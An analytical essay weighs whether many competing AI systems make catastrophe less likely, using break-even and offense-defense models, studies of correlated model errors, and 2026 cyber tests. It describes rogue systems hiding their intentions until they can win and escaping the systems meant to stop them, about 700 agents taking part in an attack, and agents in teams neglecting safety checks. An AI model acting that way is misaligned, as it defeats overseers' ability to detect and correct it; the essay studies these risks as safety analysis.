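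As Alexander states, the objection assumes that AI will go from below human ability to far above it very quickly, and that such a system will be very hard to control without long preparation. If progress were slow and control easy, he expected that there would be many roughly equal systems and that OpenAI's plan would make the most sense.

By 2026 his view of open-weight models had softened, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he describes himself as neutral. He explains that AI progress takes enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it much. In the 2010s, he and others had instead pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and turn anyone into a leading developer. He also points out that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead. If they were safe, they could use those months to warn people and prepare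 defenses. But he adds that nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably safe, so the closed models can't be counted on to do this.

Alexander expects governments to ignore the threat of human misuse until the first disaster and then react strongly. He thinks criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. For bioterrorism, he expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first AI-assisted attack may kill only a few people and still lead to a ban. He does not expect such early warnings from a superintelligence, because it would hide its intentions until it could win.

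Alexander's argument about bioterrorism requires a weak attack to happen before a strong one becomes possible. Binder's data include 28 attacks with biological agents in 35 years, or 0.8 a year. At that rate, if AI took a year to go from doubling the deaths from an attack to multiplying them a thousandfold, the chance of at least one attack in that time would be 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 percent. If it took three months, the chance would be 18 percent. Alexander acknowledges that a weak attack might not come first, but he expects AI to make attempts more frequent too, and he thinks hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments.

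### A break-even model

Altman and Alexander disagree about a quantity that a simple model can isolate. Suppose there are N AI systems, and each has an independent chance q of going wrong in a way that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Each failure has a chance s of getting past all the other systems. Then

**P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − qs)^N**

A single unopposed system has an s of 1, so the risk is q. With N systems the risk is about N × q × s, which is lower than q only if s is below about 1/N. Ten systems are therefore safer than one only if the other nine together stop more than about 90 percent of failures, and for a hundred systems the figure rises to about 99 percent.

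The table uses a q of 1 percent and three assumptions about s.

| Systems | The others together always stop half of failures | Each other system independently stops a tenth | Each other system independently stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 3.8% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.3% | near 0 |

If each of the other systems stops half of the failures that reach it, s halves with every system added. With ten systems, s is 1/512 and the risk almost disappears. If each stops only a tenth, the risk nearly quadruples before it falls, and it does not drop below 1 percent until there are 35 systems. Moving from one system to a few could therefore make the world more dangerous, even if having hundreds would make it very safe.

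A flaw that all the systems share limits how far the risk can fall, because the systems that should stop a failure fail at the same moment. If such a flaw accounts for half of each system's 1 percent risk, the total risk stays at 0.5 percent or more however many systems there are. With ten systems, each stopping half of the failures that the shared flaw doesn't cause, the total would be about 0.51 percent. That is about half the risk of a single system and 26 times the 0.02 percent in the table.

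The model also assumes that failed systems do not help one another. With ten systems and a q of 1 percent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.4 percent. If any two failed systems could together overpower the other eight, the risk would be at least 0.4 percent, more than 20 times the figure in the table. And the model holds q fixed, although competition among more developers could raise it.

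### When only the strongest system matters

In *“Redundant” AI alignment*, the blogger quevivasbien calculates whether the other AI systems could stop a rogue one, instead of choosing a value for s. In this model, each system has a capability drawn at random from the same distribution and some chance of going rogue. The others can shut a rogue system down if their combined strength exceeds its capability.

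In the least hopeful version, the systems can't combine their strength, so only the most capable one can escape. The risk is then the chance that this one goes rogue. A system picked at random has a 1 in N chance of being the most capable, so s averages 1/N. This is the break-even point, where adding systems doesn't change the risk. If more capable systems are also more likely to go rogue, adding systems raises the risk, because the best of a hundred is usually more capable than the best of ten.

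The result depends on how well the systems cooperate. When M systems work together, the blogger adds up their capabilities and multiplies the total by M^(−c), where c measures how hard it is to cooperate. Suppose a rogue system has a capability of 4 and nine others have 1 each. If cooperation is perfect, c is 0 and the nine have a combined strength of 9, which is enough to stop the rogue. If c is 0.5, their combined strength is only 3 and the rogue escapes. Stopping it would take 17 of them. If c is 1 or more, they gain nothing by working together.

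A rogue may have other advantages, such as being able to hide until the best moment. The blogger accounts for these by multiplying the others' strength by a factor that is typically about 0.37. Even nine perfectly cooperating systems would then have a strength of only about 3.3, so the rogue would escape again.

The blogger then ran simulations with a range of plausible inputs and an average 5 percent chance of a system going rogue. While the systems are still fairly similar, the risk is 15 percent or less in 95 percent of the results with ten systems, and the blogger is very confident that it is 1 percent or less with 200. But if improvements build on one another, the leaders pull further ahead over time, and risks above 10 percent later remain quite likely even with 200 systems. The inputs are guesses, so these percentages are not forecasts. The simulations are more useful for showing that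 the number of systems matters much less when one of them is far ahead, which is the case Altman feared.

A government that found a rogue AI might order all AI systems to shut down, including the guardians best able to find copies of the rogue. Leaving the guardians on is also risky. To keep up with a rogue, they might have to act faster than people can approve their decisions, and a guardian with that much authority is more dangerous if it fails. If the extra authority halves s but doubles q, the risk stays the same.

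The AI researcher Paul Christiano has discussed a more hopeful idea, which he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that systems working for people can copy whatever strategy a rogue system uses to gain influence, so the side that starts with most of the resources should keep most of them. The assumption is least convincing where the two sides have different needs. For example, a rogue system that does not need living people can threaten them with a pandemic, but a system that wants to protect people gains little by copying the threat.

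### Weakest links and best shots

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two kinds of shared protection that respond in opposite ways to a larger group. His example of a weakest-link good was an island where each landowner builds part of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so everyone's safety depends on the least careful owner. His example of a best-shot good was a ring of missile batteries defending a city against one incoming missile. A single hit is enough to stop it, so the city's safety depends on the best battery.

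Suppose each developer's skill at safety is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With one developer, the average is 0.5. With nine, the least skilled averages 0.1 and the most skilled averages 0.9. Adding developers therefore reduces safety on average if it depends on the least skilled developer (a weakest-link good), but increases it if it depends on the most skilled (a best-shot good).

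Alexander's 2015 essay treats AI safety as a weakest-link good, while Altman and LeCun treat it as closer to a best-shot good. The first view is right about prevention, because keeping every system from going wrong depends on the least careful developer. The second is right about response, because one good defender may be enough to stop a system that has already gone wrong, if that defender notices in time and the damage isn't already irreversible.

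Hirshleifer also considered who would pay for the protection. A landowner who builds a low wall gets flooded too, so he has some reason to build it high enough. With a best-shot good, everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to provide it. A world that relies on rival AI systems to catch a rogue one could therefore have many systems able to do it but few owners who have paid for the work.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

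In the break-even model, the risk depends on whether the guardians miss different failures. If each of nine guardians independently stops half of all failures, s is 1/512. If all nine miss the same half and catch the rest, s is 1/2. With ten systems, the risk is 0.02 percent in the first case and 4.9 percent in the second. Testing the guardians one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each stops half of all failures in both cases.

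Research suggests language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved, and that models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

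These shared errors are a reason not to treat two companies' models as independent without evidence, although a shared weakness in multiple-choice questions does not prove a shared tendency to go rogue. Security tests in the summer of 2026 provided another reason. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during such tests. The companies were running similar kinds of tests, so the common cause may have been the tests rather than the models.

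Copies of a single model are even less independent. Wolf's account of the Hugging Face attack describes about 1,200 AI agents working on the same problem, about 700 of which took part in the attack. In the break-even model, those 1,200 agents count as much closer to one system than to 1,200.

Small differences between copies can make a group behave better, at least in simple tasks. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents each chose between two resources. A group could complete all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents asked for the first resource and at least two for the second. The instructions gave the agents in some groups the same number and those in other groups different numbers. For one model, total requests for the first resource hardly changed, from 160 of 216 with the same number to 158 with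 different ones. But different numbers spread those requests more evenly across groups, so that nine of the 24 groups with different numbers completed every job.

Varying the instructions this way can stop agents from all making the same choice when either choice is acceptable, but it is unlikely to remove a flaw they acquired in training. Guardians built by different companies with different data and methods would be a better safeguard, but someone would have to test how often they miss the same failures.

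### Agents that leave the checking to others

Having more guardians can also make each one less watchful. In the 1960s, psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they thought others were present. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports a similar effect, called diffusion of responsibility, in teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. Although each agent had safety training, agents in teams checked less than agents working alone and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

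This effect could cancel the benefit of extra guardians. Suppose a single guardian catches half of all failures. Nine guardians that each worked as hard would let through only one failure in 512. If the nine instead divided one guardian's effort, so that each had a ninth of the original chance of catching a failure, they would let through (1 − 0.5/9)^9, or about 60 percent, which is slightly worse than the 50 percent that a single guardian lets through.

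In *Aligning AI Teams*, group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably solve the problem, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification helped. But relying on a safety lead is partly a return to relying on a single system. If the other systems stopped checking, a lead watching ten systems would have to catch about 90 percent of failures just to match the risk of one unchecked system, and the lead would also have to be reliable.

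Agents that serve different users can work together poorly even when no safety problem is involved. *Worse Together* (2026) compared a single coordinator serving several users with one agent per user in four simulated settings. The separate agents often did worse, partly because some participated less over time, left work unfinished or failed to get a request through to another agent. Adding a team lead or better guidance could restore performance, but real shared workplaces may have neither. The size and direction of the gap depended on the model and the task.

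The agents in both studies were supposed to be working together, so neither study tested whether AI systems could defeat a hostile one. The studies are better evidence about whether agents notice a problem and tell someone, which has to happen first. If agents often fail at that when their only task is to cooperate, it would be a mistake to assume that rival companies' systems will cooperate smoothly in an emergency. In quevivasbien's terms, c is probably well above zero.

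### When more effort helps the defender

Even guardians that work well together must be able to defeat an attacker. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple models of invasions and of attacks on software, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

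A made-up program with ten serious flaws shows why. Attackers and defenders search independently, and each side has the same chance f of finding any given flaw. Defenders fix everything they find, and an attack succeeds if the attackers find at least one flaw that the defenders have missed. That happens for a given flaw with probability f × (1 − f), so

**P(successful attack) = 1 − [1 − f(1 − f)]^10**

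| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% |

Software is most at risk when attackers and defenders are both moderately good at finding flaws. Attackers rarely find any when both sides are bad at it, and few flaws are left when both are excellent. AI that helps both sides equally could therefore increase the danger before reducing it.

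Similarity between AI systems helps defenders here, although it hurts when systems that check one another share blind spots. If attackers and defenders use the same model and it leads both to the same flaws, defenders who search first can fix nearly everything the attackers would find. This is a good argument for letting defenders use a powerful model before anyone publishes it.

The calculation leaves out two difficulties. Programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so defenders must keep searching. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect an organization until it installs the repair. If defenders have found 99 percent of the flaws but a tenth of organizations have not installed the repairs, attackers who are equally good at finding flaws will almost certainly find a way into those organizations.

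### Attack and defense in 2026

The evidence so far suggests that defenders are better at finding flaws than at getting everyone to fix them. Software makers released fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026. By November, large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, attributes these figures to Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By then, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

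Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, which it linked partly to cheap and capable open models. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. That fits a weakest-link problem, in which the best defenders may be safer than ever while attackers reach organizations that neglected basic precautions. The rise in attacks does not show how s has changed, because nobody has published the share of attempts that succeed.

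Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains why the same AI may help attackers more than defenders. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, but a defender often can't tell whether a precaution worked. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each defensive action. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing reports for human analysts, and says that autonomous defense is not yet ready to rely on.

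If he is right, adding equal numbers of equally capable AI systems to both sides would not keep the balance. The defenders would need better systems, more authority to act, or an easier job.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its hardest test of AI hacking so far. The test was a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which the institute and a security company had spent five months building. The network followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 attempts that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for the newer model. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

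GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts the 95 percent lower confidence limit on its success rate at about 78 percent, but only for this network under these conditions. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

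The test's lack of a security team matters most for the balance-of-power argument. The test measured what an AI attacker can do when nobody responds to the attack, whereas s is the chance that an attack succeeds against an active defense. The result is therefore strong evidence that passive defenses, even good ones, are no longer enough against the best models, but it doesn't show whether an equally capable AI defender would have stopped the attack.

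The low cost makes the defender's task harder. If active defenders cut the attacker's chance of success to 10 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would still have a 65 percent chance of at least one success and would typically cost about $1,700. To keep the chance over ten attempts below 5 percent, the defenders would have to hold the chance of success per attempt below about 0.5 percent, or learn enough from the first failed attempts to block the rest. A useful next test would put a capable AI defender on the same network and measure how often the attacker still gets through.

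### How far this carries over to biology

Attacks on computers are easier to study than engineered pandemics, but they are a poor guide to them. An AI system can carry out an entire attack on a computer network by itself, while someone who wants to make a virus still needs a laboratory and practical skill. In the Active Site trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably help novices with that work. Biology also lacks the clear signal that Chismon describes. A hacker learns within seconds whether an attack has worked, but a biological experiment can take days or weeks, and no laboratory test can fully show how a virus would spread among people. Rapid progress in hacking is therefore weak evidence of equal progress toward biological weapons.

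Defense is harder in biology too. In the calculation with ten software flaws, defenders win once they find nearly all the flaws, because finding one almost amounts to fixing it. Once programmers have repaired a flaw, they can send the repair to millions of computers in a day. But knowing that people are vulnerable to a virus does not protect them. A vaccine has to be designed, tested and manufactured before it reaches people, and an AI guardian could speed up some of these steps much more than others.

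Some biological defenses are best-shot goods. If one laboratory develops a good vaccine, everyone can use it, and having many AI systems work on the problem separately would raise the chance that one succeeds. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is closer to a weakest-link good, because a single company that doesn't screen could supply an attacker whom all the others had refused. Adding AI systems would do little about that company unless a law required it to screen.

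Defenders of computer networks can also lose often and learn from each defeat, but a highly contagious virus might need to escape only once. A low s therefore matters much more in biology, but it is also much harder to measure there because attempts are scarce.

An estimate should therefore use a separate s for each kind of attack. Suppose that ten AI systems each have a 1 percent chance of trying to cause a catastrophe through computers and another 1 percent chance of trying to do so with a biological virus. If the other systems stop 99 percent of the computer attacks but only half of the biological ones, the risk is 0.1 percent from computer attacks and 4.9 percent from biological ones. Better AI defense of computer networks could remove at most about a fiftieth of the total. Faster vaccine production, cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment would reduce the biological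 risk, and they would also help against human attackers and laboratory accidents.
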